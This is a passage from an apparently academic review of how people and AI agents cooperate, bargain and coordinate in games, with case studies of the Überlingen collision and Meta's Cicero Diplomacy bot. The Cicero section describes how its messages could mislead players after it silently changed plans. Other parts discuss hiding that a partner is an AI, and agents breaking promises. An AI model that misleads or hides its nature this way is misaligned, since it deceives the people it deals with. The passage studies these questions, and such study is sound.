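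The participants misjudged the model, expecting more generous opening offers and slower agreement. The model also did not bargain purely for its own gain. It opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. When it rejected a person's offer, it usually proposed a split that gave the person more than half. In 40 of 41 such cases, its proposal would have left it worse off than the offer it had just rejected.

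In a third version, half the participants' payments on average came from what an AI had earned against someone else. Participants could infer from this that the AI's points might go to a person. Their opening offers hardly changed (38.3), but they accepted 98 per cent of the AI's offers of less than half, compared with 86 per cent when the AI's points went to nobody. Refusing such an offer destroys the AI's points and so might hurt a person. People seem to have cared more about avoiding this than about the chance to be generous. If this holds more widely, Godazgar and colleagues may have found so little benefit from the delegate description partly because people in their game showed their attitudes mainly through their offers.

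In the Osaka experiment, people offered the model about 8 per cent less than they offered a person. In the three-player game, human-labelled players each faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, and offered the AI about 28 per cent less. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but one would expect a larger drop in the bigger group, because a proposer there can reach a deal without the AI's agreement, which is impossible in a pair.

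### AI advisers, coaches and delegates

AI can also enter a negotiation without anyone else knowing. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and kept the values private. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them to trade.

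Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player could not overrule it. Players could decline help on any turn, and nobody could see who was using it.

Groups of people without AI captured 54 per cent of the greatest possible gains. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more, while the adviser added less than 1 point and the coach less than 3. Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate's effect as significant in their summary, but it is not significant after their own correction for three comparisons. They also did not randomly assign groups to work with or without AI. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment,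 *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), though the recruitment, pay and rules were the same.

Even so, 44 per cent of people said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and only 19 per cent said they would choose the delegate. Zhu and colleagues argue that people make poor use of good advice. Those who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it, and most users of the coach ignored its comments. On this view, users made a behaviour error about their own AI by underrating its proposals. The instructions deliberately left out how well the model played, so users had little basis for judging them.

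The trades don't quite fit this explanation. People made about as many accepted proposals with the adviser's help as the delegate made (158 against 160), and these created almost as much value (3.2 against 3.3). The difference was in the proposals people made on their own, which created 3.1 in games with the delegate and only 2.7 in games with the adviser. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers raised the standard for everybody, but the adviser's offers should have done the same. As they acknowledge, skilled players may have been more inclined to bargain for themselves when the alternative was handing over control. The model also took about ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left people less time to think about its advice.

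*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* suggests that people can also misjudge an AI bargainer by expecting it to behave like another kind of AI they have dealt with. In the same kind of game, people made concessions and followed norms of fairness. Language models bargained cautiously, and others usually accepted their offers. Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates by the rules of probability, pushed hard for gains and had many offers rejected.

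The players in *Choose Your Agent* did not know who was using AI, so they could not offer a delegate less for being one. Godazgar and colleagues studied the AI label with no AI behind it. Someone who openly sent an AI to bargain for her might get both a gain and a penalty. The gain from access to the delegate was 16 per cent of what people earned otherwise, and the penalty for the AI label was about the same, at 18 per cent. The games are very different and the gain is uncertain, so this comparison doesn't show whether she would earn more overall.

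### Contributions that nobody can trace

Bargainers can single out an AI because they deal with each opponent by name. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested a setting where players cannot do this. Three people and a scripted bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four players.

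A player who contributes a token gets back 0.375 of it, so she always earns more by keeping it, but each contributed token gives the group a net gain of half a token. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens. If one keeps everything and the other three contribute everything, he ends with 212.5 and they end with 112.5 each.

The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Some participants saw it labelled as a person and others as an AI. After each round they learned only the group's total. If the total is 240 and one player gave 60, she knows that the other three gave 180 between them, but not whether they gave 60 each or the bot gave nothing and the two people gave 90 each.

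The 236 participants contributed about equally under both labels, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an average difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Contributions depended mainly on what the participant and the group had given in the previous round. The bot's strategy also made little difference. Participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone from their group, and they cooperated about as often whichever label the bot had been given.

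Mutzner and colleagues had predicted less cooperation under the AI label, because experimenters find a machine penalty in pairs. They think the penalty was absent here because participants saw only anonymous totals. This is plausible, since a participant could give less to the AI only by also giving less to the other two people. But no group saw individual contributions, so the experiment could not show whether the penalty would have appeared if they had been visible. The AI was also only one of four members, and participants may have cared mostly about the other two people.

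In this setting, people's mistakes about the AI did no visible harm, but people could not use the feedback to correct them. Contributions fell gradually over the ten rounds. A participant who suspected the AI of keeping its tokens could have taken the falling totals as proof, even if the AI was giving everything and the people were cutting back. For the same reason, participants would not credit a reliable AI for its contributions.

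### Reaching a target together

In a collective-risk game, contributions are useful only if they reach a target, whereas in a public goods game every contribution adds a little. Each member can contribute a share of her savings. If enough members contribute, they all keep the savings they have left. Otherwise, they all risk losing them. Researchers use the game as a simple model of climate agreements and vaccination.

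Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *The art of compensation*, modelled what happens when some members are AI agents with fixed habits. Let *c* be the share of her savings that a member contributes, and let *r* be the chance of losing everything if the group misses the target. Her contribution makes a difference only if the group would otherwise fall exactly one short. If the probability of that is *q*, contributing pays when

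*q* > *c*/*r*

Terrucha and colleagues used *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.9 for much of their analysis, and with these values *q* must exceed one ninth.

Suppose a group of three people and three AI agents needs three contributions to reach its target. If the agents always contribute, the group reaches the target without the people's help, so *q* is 0 and no person has a selfish reason to contribute. If the agents never contribute, all three people must. Each person should then contribute if she thinks the probability that both of the others will is above one ninth. If the other two decide independently, it is enough for each to be more than one-third likely to contribute.

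The simulated learners that stood in for people behaved in much this way. They held no beliefs about the AI agents but tended to copy whichever choice had earned others more. When reliable agents could meet the target alone, the learners had little incentive to contribute and largely stopped. When the agents rarely contributed and the risk was high, the learners contributed more to compensate. But when the target required five of the six members to contribute, adding reliable agents made the learners contribute more, because the target was now achievable.

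People can reasonably contribute less when their group includes a reliable AI, though this may be unfair to whoever pays for the AI's contributions. It becomes a mistake when they overrate the AI. In the model, the AI agents in a group either all contribute or all fail to, as copies of one system might. Suppose they all contribute 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the average share of their savings that each person keeps, depending on what the three people do.

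| How often the AI agents contribute | All three people contribute | None of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 100% |
| 70% of the time | 90% | 73% |

In this example, people lose more by trusting the agents too much than by trusting them too little. If they wrongly believe that the agents always contribute, they stop contributing and keep 73 per cent when they could have kept 90. If they think perfectly reliable agents contribute only 70 per cent of the time, they contribute unnecessarily and keep 90 per cent when they could have kept everything. Even when a person is sure that the other two people will contribute, she should stop contributing only if the agents are at least 89 per cent reliable.

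*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied the game with real people and artificial agents. As Terrucha and colleagues describe the results, groups avoided the loss more often when agents replaced all the people. But groups of three people and three agents did no better than groups of people alone, even though the same kind of agents had succeeded in groups without people. The people in the mixed groups still earned more on average.

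Those results suggest that people held back and let the agents contribute more. They don't show whether people overestimated what the agents would contribute or simply preferred that others contribute, so it is unclear whether better information about the agents would help.

### Coordinating without a model

People and bots can sometimes coordinate even when nobody understands the bots at all. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave networks of people a colouring problem, in which each player picks a colour and the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same one. Bots that occasionally chose colours at random helped the groups solve it.

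Mistakes can help, as a small example shows. Four players, A to D, stand in a line, and each can be red or blue. Each player sees only her immediate neighbours and changes colour only if that would leave her with fewer clashes. A is a bot that also sometimes changes colour at random.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | blue | red | 1 |
| A changes at random | blue | blue | blue | red | 2 |
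| B responds | blue | red | blue | red | 0 |

At the start, B and C clash. If B turned red she would clash with A instead, and if C turned red he would clash with D, so neither gains by changing. A and D have no clashes and so no reason to change. The group is stuck with one clash even though everyone is making a best reply. The bot's random change briefly adds a second clash, because B now clashes with both her neighbors. This gives her a reason to turn red, which removes both clashes and leaves the group with none.

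A bot that never moved at random would leave the group where it was, but too much randomness would also be a problem. If A changed colour constantly, it would often be red again before B had responded.

B doesn't need to know what A wants, how it decides or whether it is a bot. Even if she wrongly believed that A turned blue as part of a plan, she would still make the right move, because she can choose it from the colours she sees. Knowing about the bot need not make any difference as long as she keeps responding to those colours. It could do harm if she learned that A sometimes moves by accident and decided to wait for it to change back. The group would then stay stuck, even though her model of A had become more accurate.

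This works because all the players want the same result and each can immediately see when something is wrong. Neither was true of the three-player bargainers. A bot moving at random around their grid would have broken up agreements while the points lost value, and the players would still have disagreed about who should get what.

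## What corrects mistaken models: conversation, disclosure and experience

The players in the colouring problem could see every clash, so they didn't need a model of the bot. Group members who can't see what is going wrong have to correct their models of each other, and each remedy works on only some errors.

| Remedy | Errors it can correct | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Behaviour errors, and goal errors if members have no reason to lie | Someone gains by lying, or the listener doesn't act on what she hears |
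| Disclosure | Goal and reasoning errors, if it covers whom an AI acts for and how it decides | It consists only of the label "AI" |
| Experience | Behaviour errors that the members' own choices expose | Members avoid those choices, or apply the lesson to a different partner |
| A monitoring agent | Behaviour errors, and mistakes about what others know | The monitor's own model is wrong |

Second-order errors are the hardest to correct, because someone has to say what she believes about the other member. Correcting errors also won't help much if people already understand a machine and still exploit it.

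### Conversation

Talk doesn't bind the speaker, so its value depends on whether she has a reason to lie. In the stag hunt used earlier, someone who means to hunt rabbit gets 3 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by promising to hunt stag. Suppose her partner puts the chance that she will hunt stag at 0.6 but needs it to be 0.75 before he will hunt stag himself, and she then says that she will. If all stag hunters say this and a fraction ε of rabbit hunters say it too, his estimate should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4ε), which is above 0.75 as long as fewer than half of rabbit hunters lie. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 5 if her partner cooperates and 1 if he doesn't, so every selfish defector should promise to cooperate. That makes ε equal to 1, so hearing the promise shouldn't change his estimate.

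Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, studied a game called the Block Dilemma, which has more than one way to cooperate. Two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks, which vary in colour and shape, until each has three. A player earns the sum of the numbers on their blocks if the blocks share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common, and loses money otherwise. The players do best if one takes the squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. This is risky, because whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to give them up next time. Both players can instead take a moderately good set every round, which is safer but earns them less.

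Forty people played 15 rounds in pairs. None of the ten pairs who had to stay silent took turns with the squares. Most settled on the safer solution, and these players averaged 67 cents a round. Turn-taking was common among pairs who could talk, and some began in the first round. Players in this condition averaged $1.08. Talking helped them notice the better solution, agree on it and settle who should go first. One player thought he could keep taking the squares, and stopped only after his partner threatened to spoil a round and then did so. But in another pair, one player proposed an inferior arrangement and the other accepted it without checking the sums.

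Whiting and colleagues also tested a learning program called S#. They report that in earlier work by Crandall and colleagues (2018), S# could establish cooperation with people in a variety of repeated games when the two sides could exchange messages. Without messages it often failed, although it did much better with other machines like itself. This may be because silent people and silent bots favor different solutions. In the Block Dilemma, silent pairs of S# bots often learned to take turns and almost never used the safer solution that silent people preferred.

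The difference arises because S# chooses only among strategies that could pay at least as much as its *aspiration level*, which starts high and moves towards what it earns. Suppose the level starts at 100 cents, the safer solution pays 70, and S# is earning 20 because the players keep spoiling each other's sets. If the level moves a tenth of the way towards 20 after each round, it takes five rounds to fall below 70. S# therefore cannot choose the solution its human partner prefers for the first third of the game.

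Whiting and colleagues then had 45 people play with a robot running S#. All of them could speak to the robot using a list of set phrases, but the robot's signals varied. When it gave none, the players cooperated in about a quarter of rounds. When it announced its plans and expectations, expressed feelings or did both, the rate more than doubled. Listening to people's proposals was evidently not enough. When the robot gave no signals, three of the eight people who proposed taking turns achieved it, compared with 23 of the 28 who discussed it with a robot that gave signals.

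Some failures were not caused by misunderstanding. Two people proposed taking turns and then refused to let the robot have the squares. In 12 of the 22 games where the robot announced its plans, it proposed that it always take the squares, while people proposed this for themselves in four. The robot's statements of what it expected from people are the closest thing to a remedy for second-order errors in these experiments, but Whiting and colleagues did not test them separately from its proposals.

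### Why unconditional kindness failed

The argument above implies that promises should be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested this with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner every time, and the partners sent each other two messages before choosing. The AI agents ran on GPT-4 and were instructed to be selfish, cooperative (seeking the best joint result) or fair (caring about both players' results, but slightly more about their own).

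All three kinds of agent often reached agreements to cooperate. The selfish agents frequently broke theirs, and people cooperated less with them, as one would expect. The cooperative agents kept their promises, but people broke more promises to them than to the fair agents, and cooperated with them less than with other people.

People judged the cooperative agents correctly. They rated these agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, and rated their messages above the fair agents' messages on every measure of quality. Neither distrust nor poor communication can therefore explain the result. The simplest explanation is that some people saw that they could exploit the cooperative agents and the agents would still cooperate.

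Beliefs about other people may have mattered too. After the game, participants estimated how often others in the same position had cooperated, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who had played with cooperative agents split between high and low estimates. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates of any group, including those who had played with people. These estimates predicted a participant's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, though participants may have based them partly on their own choices.

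The experimenters suggest that people are willing to cooperate if others do, and respond best to partners who behave the same way. Fair agents sometimes broke an agreement, mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Such conditional cooperation is closer to Sugden's mutually assured team reasoning than unconditional cooperation is.

Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke a few of their promises, about 18 per cent according to the published coefficients. This is no reason to make an agent unreliable, because the three kinds of agent differed in many other ways and this pattern may only reflect those differences. Fair agents did not fully remove the machine penalty. People broke agreements with them more often than with other people, but also made more agreements with them, which seems to be why overall cooperation was about equal.

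### When agents talk and still fail

In a test with coding agents and no people, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that conversation often didn't work well even though the agents shared a goal and so had little reason to lie. Two agents each added a feature to the same software, working in separate copies, and could message each other at any time. A program then merged their work and tested it. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

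Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. On a separate set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures. The most common cause, at 42 per cent, was that one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Only 26 per cent were breakdowns in communication itself, such as an unanswered question. The researchers suggest that models may learn in training to doubt claims they cannot check, which makes coordination harder when neither agent can see the other's copy. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

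Pairs whose first message included a plan had conflicting edits 29 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for other pairs. Successful agents also named exact files and lines, and confirmed with each other how the work was divided. Confirmation brings a pair closer to common knowledge, because an agent that has announced a plan doesn't otherwise know whether its partner has understood it.

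### Disclosure

Telling people that a partner is an AI corrects one belief, but it can also make them less cooperative. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a script that the experimenters called either a bot or another person. The bot label reduced the odds of cooperation (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of not cooperating) by about two thirds in the first experiment and about half in the second.

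One response is to hide which group members are AIs. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues reported evidence in 2019 of a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* cites their work for the claim that concealment can reduce the machine penalty.

Hiding that a partner is a machine doesn't help if the problem is how the machine plays. Whiting and colleagues had ten people play the Block Dilemma in silence with a human stand-in who secretly made the moves that S# chose. The results were similar to those with the silent robot, and these people earned only about half as much as people whose human partner chose their own moves. Concealment may also be unnecessary if the machine behaves well. When the experimenters told students only that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans", fair agents again did about as well as people.

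Even when hiding a machine's identity raises cooperation, the gain may not be worth having. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a person who knows her partner is a machine and defects gets 5 points if it cooperates. If she mistakes it for a person and cooperates, she gets 3. The pair's total rises from 5 to 6, but if nobody receives the machine's points, the only real effect is that she loses 2 points.

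If someone receives the machine's earnings, the designers could tell the person dealing with the machine. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, most of the drop in sharing disappeared when people knew that another participant would receive those earnings. The case for concealing that a partner is a machine is strongest where people would exploit it even if they knew it was acting for someone. But concealment works there by withholding a fact that would change their choice, which is a good reason to think they are entitled to know it.

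The label gives people very little information. An AI scheduling assistant could also disclose whom it acts for, whether it adapts to other people's choices or works out a joint plan, and what it thinks each person wants. The last disclosure would show people how the assistant sees them and let them correct it. None of these experiments tested such a full disclosure.

### Experience

Experience can correct a behaviour error only if someone makes the choice that would expose it, which the rabbit hunters never did. Harrell and Traeger's participants had a better chance to learn because they saw their partner's choice after every round. The partner was a script that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. Over the ten rounds, participants cooperated more with the cooperative and tit-for-tat scripts than with the random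 one, and least with the script that always defected.

Better predictions did not always produce more cooperation. Over time, people became less cooperative with an always-cooperating bot than with an always-cooperating "person". They also kept cooperating longer with an always-defecting bot than with a "person" who did the same. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may have tolerated from a bot what they would not accept from a person.

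Each participant then played ten rounds with a new partner who really was a person. Those who had played with a labelled bot cooperated less with this person than those who thought they had played with a human. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 0.74 times as high, which would lower a 60 per cent rate of cooperation to about 53 per cent. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but in that experiment people who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that the new partner was human, which could explain some of it. The two groups did not differ in this suspicion in the second experiment.

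The earlier partner's behaviour also affected cooperation with the new person. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating were about 1.9 times as high for people who had met a tit-for-tat partner as for those who had met the random script, and 1.6 times as high for those who had met the unconditional cooperator. These benefits faded within about five rounds. Having met a constant defector made no difference at first but reduced cooperation from about the fourth round onwards. These effects were about as strong when the earlier partner was a "bot" as when it was a "person".

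Harrell and Traeger matched people at random in the second experiment, so a participant's first partner's behaviour didn't predict her second's. If she expected the two to behave alike, she made a behaviour error about a person because of what she had learned from a scripted bot. But she may have carried over a mood instead of an expectation. People felt less empathy for a bot before the first game began, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. The experiments also had no group that skipped the first game, so they don't show whether playing with a bot makes people less cooperative than they would have been without it.

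In a mixed group, a bad experience with an AI member could make the people distrust each other, and they would have no obvious reason to trace the distrust back to the AI.

### Watching the group for diverging beliefs

Conversation and experience rely on members to notice their own mistakes. An agent could instead watch the group, estimate what each member believes and step in when those beliefs diverge.

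*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) uses records of 29 five-person teams that tried to solve a fictional art theft by chat. Each member had one clue that everyone shared and one that only she had. In such tasks, people tend to assume that others already know what they know, so they often keep useful clues to themselves. This mistake leads to behaviour errors, since each member may expect her colleagues to name the suspect she would name, though it is not itself one of the four kinds of error.

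Westby and Riedl gave each person a "shadow", a program that was given the same clues and messages she had seen. The shadow kept one set of probabilities for what she believed about the five suspects and another for each teammate she could chat with. Westby and Riedl coded the messages by hand, from "strong no" to "strong yes", and the shadow used them to update its estimates with a form of Bayes' rule that gave surprising messages more weight. With settings chosen to do well on these same records, the shadows named the culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the people, partly because people gave too little weight to vague hints that someone was innocent.

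A shadow decided what to pass on by finding the message that would bring a teammate's beliefs closest to those of its own person, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two suspects. Ann puts the probability that the first is guilty at 0.8, and Ben seems to put it at 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.19. A clue that moved Ben to 0.75 would reduce the divergence to 0.01, and one that moved him to 0.4 would raise it to 0.33, so Ann's shadow sends the first clue.

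In a simulation, these messages raised the shadows' accuracy to 82 per cent, while randomly chosen messages raised it to 79 per cent. No people received the messages, and they might gain less from them than the shadows did, because people in the original teams did worse when they had more partners to chat with.

An AI coach has helped people in a live trial. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) paired 60 people with a robot teammate and gave half of the people the coach. In one task, each pair had to lift three heavy boxes together without talking or seeing the whole room. In the other, they rescued seven flood victims, some of whom needed both rescuers. The coach, which had a full view, used a model of human behaviour learned from 40 other people to infer where each teammate was heading. It then compared the expected result with that of the best shared plan. In the box task, it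 paused the game and suggested a move only if it predicted that doing so would save more than six steps.

Pairs with a coach scored 90.8 in the box task, compared with 78.6 for the others, a saving of about 12 steps even after subtracting one for each interruption. In the flood task, they saved 6.1 victims instead of 5.3. The coach interrupted only about four times per game in the first task and twice in the second. But the coach saw more than the players and told them what to do, so the trial doesn't show that people came to understand the robot any better.

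A monitor can also ask a question instead of giving an answer. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained language models to slow a discussion down in this way. In one task, a group sees four cards, marked A, D, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. The 4 is not needed because nothing on its back could break the rule. In a sample discussion, the monitor asks whether turning over the 4 would reveal anything about vowels, and the group removes the 4 from its answer.

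Standard training methods are built on the assumption that an intervention will have its intended effect. Nath and colleagues show that these methods are no longer guaranteed to produce the best result when listeners resist or reinterpret the intervention. Suppose a blunt correction would solve the problem 90 per cent of the time if the group accepted it, but the group accepts only half of such corrections, so the overall success rate is 45 per cent. A question that works 70 per cent of the time when the group takes it up, which happens 80 per cent of the time, is the better choice because it succeeds 56 per cent of the time overall. An agent that ignores how the group will respond makes a behaviour error about the people it is advising.

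When group members were instructed to modify the advice, a method designed for such questions scored highest on the stricter of two accuracy measures for the card task (0.53, against 0.47 for the next best). In a second task, about weights, it also led groups to agree on more facts (8.3 against 5.8). Without those instructions, two other methods produced more agreement in the weights task. All the group members were copies of GPT-4o. The study compared only agents that intervened, so it doesn't show that slowing a discussion is better than leaving it alone.

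### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor that aims for agreement can spread a mistake. If Ann is confident about the wrong suspect, her shadow will still choose the clue that brings Ben closest to her view. The divergence falls just as it would if she were right, and the team loses the disagreement that might have led its members to reconsider.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) shows how a monitor's own assumptions can mislead it. Three people searched a virtual building for victims and left numbered markers for one another. For two of them, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victims here". The third had been given the opposite meanings, and nobody knew. A program called ToMCAT tracked what the players saw and which markers they placed, then inferred which player had the reversed meanings. It was right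 in 65 per cent of 52 missions, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In 12 further missions it was right five times, where guessing would average four, though human observers did no better than chance.

ToMCAT assumed that players used the markers as one of the two lists described. When one player used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble, the program treated this as evidence that she had the other list. It could not identify what she actually meant because its model allowed only the two lists, just as the hunter's models all left out her own influence on the AI. The program also had little evidence to use when players rarely placed markers.

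Soares and colleagues did not let ToMCAT intervene. If it had picked the wrong player and persuaded her to switch meanings, two people would have had the odd list and one the original, leaving the team as divided as before.

How sure a monitor should be before it speaks depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct intervention saves *B* steps, a wrong one loses *L*, and every interruption costs *c*. Intervening is worthwhile if the probability that the monitor is right exceeds

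(*L* + *c*)/(*B* + *L*)

If correct advice saves 10 steps, wrong advice wastes 10 and each interruption takes 1, a monitor must be right more than 55 per cent of the time to save steps overall. If people ignore bad advice and lose only the time it takes to read it, the monitor needs to be right just over 10 per cent of the time. But it can't rely on this rule if it estimates its own accuracy using the same faulty model.

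A monitor can sometimes help without knowing who is wrong. For example, ToMCAT could have prompted the three players, who were already on voice chat, to read their lists aloud.

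## Three cases: a mid-air collision, a game of Diplomacy and a shop run by an AI

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two airline crews near the German town of Überlingen were acting on different plans. They had about half a minute to find this out, whereas the players with the markers could have compared their lists at any time. The crews didn't find out in time, and their aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

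One aircraft was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each carried a TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft by their radio signals and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. The two devices coordinate, so if one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend.

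TCAS is an older kind of automation that applies fixed rules written by engineers. It is not AI in today's sense, so this was not strictly a mixed group. But a person and a machine each gave instructions for the same joint decision, and neither set of instructions took account of the other.

One aircraft had to pass above the other, and it did not matter which. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, the German federal bureau for air accidents, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, cockpit recordings and radar data.

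| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warning: traffic | TCAS warning: traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot starts to descend. TCAS instruction: climb | TCAS instruction: descend. The pilot obeys about two seconds later |
| 33 | A pilot with no duties on this flight points out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command replies: "He is guiding us down" | |
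| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS instruction: descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instruction: climb faster | |

The controller seems to have expected the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet. A few seconds after the Boeing's pilot had started to descend, he told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was there. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and TCAS sent him nothing. His first chance to learn of the descent was the Boeing crew's report, 13 seconds before the collision.

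The Tupolev's crew knew that they had two conflicting instructions, but not that the Boeing's crew had also received an instruction. The Boeing's pilots had said nothing on the frequency since the Tupolev joined it. The Tupolev's crew could have worked it out, because their own device's instruction to climb meant that the other device was probably telling the Boeing to descend. But they had only seconds, and the controller seemed sure. He may have repeated his instruction simply because nobody had acknowledged it the first time, but the crew could easily have heard it as an answer to their doubts. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead on the right, when it was on their left. In the chart of the last minute that BFU attached to its report, one of the Tupolev's pilots asks "Why below?" and the navigator expects the Boeing to pass beneath them.

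The Boeing's pilots were on the same frequency and could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, but one of them was away from his seat, and the other got an instruction from TCAS just as the controller was finishing. If they assumed that the Tupolev's crew would obey its TCAS as they obeyed theirs, they made a behaviour error too.

Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS instructions accurately. The controller's plan came too late to guarantee the required separation, but the Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet above it if it had stayed level. The crews therefore needed some other basis for choosing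 between the plans, and each relied on a different source.

The devices did not correct the mistake either. While the Tupolev was descending, its TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. Eurocontrol found that a software change that engineers had developed before the accident would have reversed the instructions. That would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had obeyed their new instruction.

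One accident can't show how crews generally choose between a person and a machine, even if the Tupolev's crew trusted the person too much and the machine too little. This accident also had several other causes. The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit that management had tolerated for years. He was handling a third aircraft from a second screen, and tried seven times to make a call on a faulty telephone system. Maintenance work had switched off the visual collision alert on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe rang him three times in the last 48 seconds and got no answer. If any of these things had been different, the crews might never have had to choose between two instructions.

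BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made the order of priority explicit. A crew must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS takes priority because it is there for occasions when the controller has missed something, though a rule that the controller always prevails would also have been consistent. As long as the order of priority is common knowledge, neither crew has to guess whom the other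 will obey.

### Cicero, 2022

The pilots had no reason to mislead each other, but players of the board game Diplomacy often do. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate, write down their moves and carry them all out at once. The powers start roughly equal, so players need allies to get ahead, but each wants to win alone and alliances tend to break. For example, England might offer to support a German move into Sweden, and Germany then has to judge whether England means it.

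In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the full game, including the negotiations, against people who did not know that it was an AI. Its designers supplemented self-play with records of human games. Cicero's method was roughly this:

1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, using a model of how people play.
2. It adjusted the predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, without letting them stray far from what people usually do.
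3. It chose its own moves as a good reply to those predictions.
4. It wrote messages to fit the moves it planned for itself and wanted from the recipient.

The last step tied Cicero's messages to its plan at the time. Cicero could still change that plan afterwards without telling anyone, so a message that matched its plan when sent could be misleading by the time the players moved.

Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Reporters concluded that it was good at negotiation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that the score alone could not show whether it won by negotiating or by choosing good moves.

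The researchers first had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, with only three of the seven players able to send messages. Those three gained about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) when they sent messages about moves than when they sent random messages from old games, a difference that could be due to chance. Players gained 2.8 more centres as France than as Russia. Talking made little difference among copies, though it might matter more with people.

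Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The copies won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

This time the players knew they were facing a bot and had to guess which opponents were Cicero. Their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. Most opponents were Cicero, however, which makes the final figure less impressive. If the scale measures success at finding bots, a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8.

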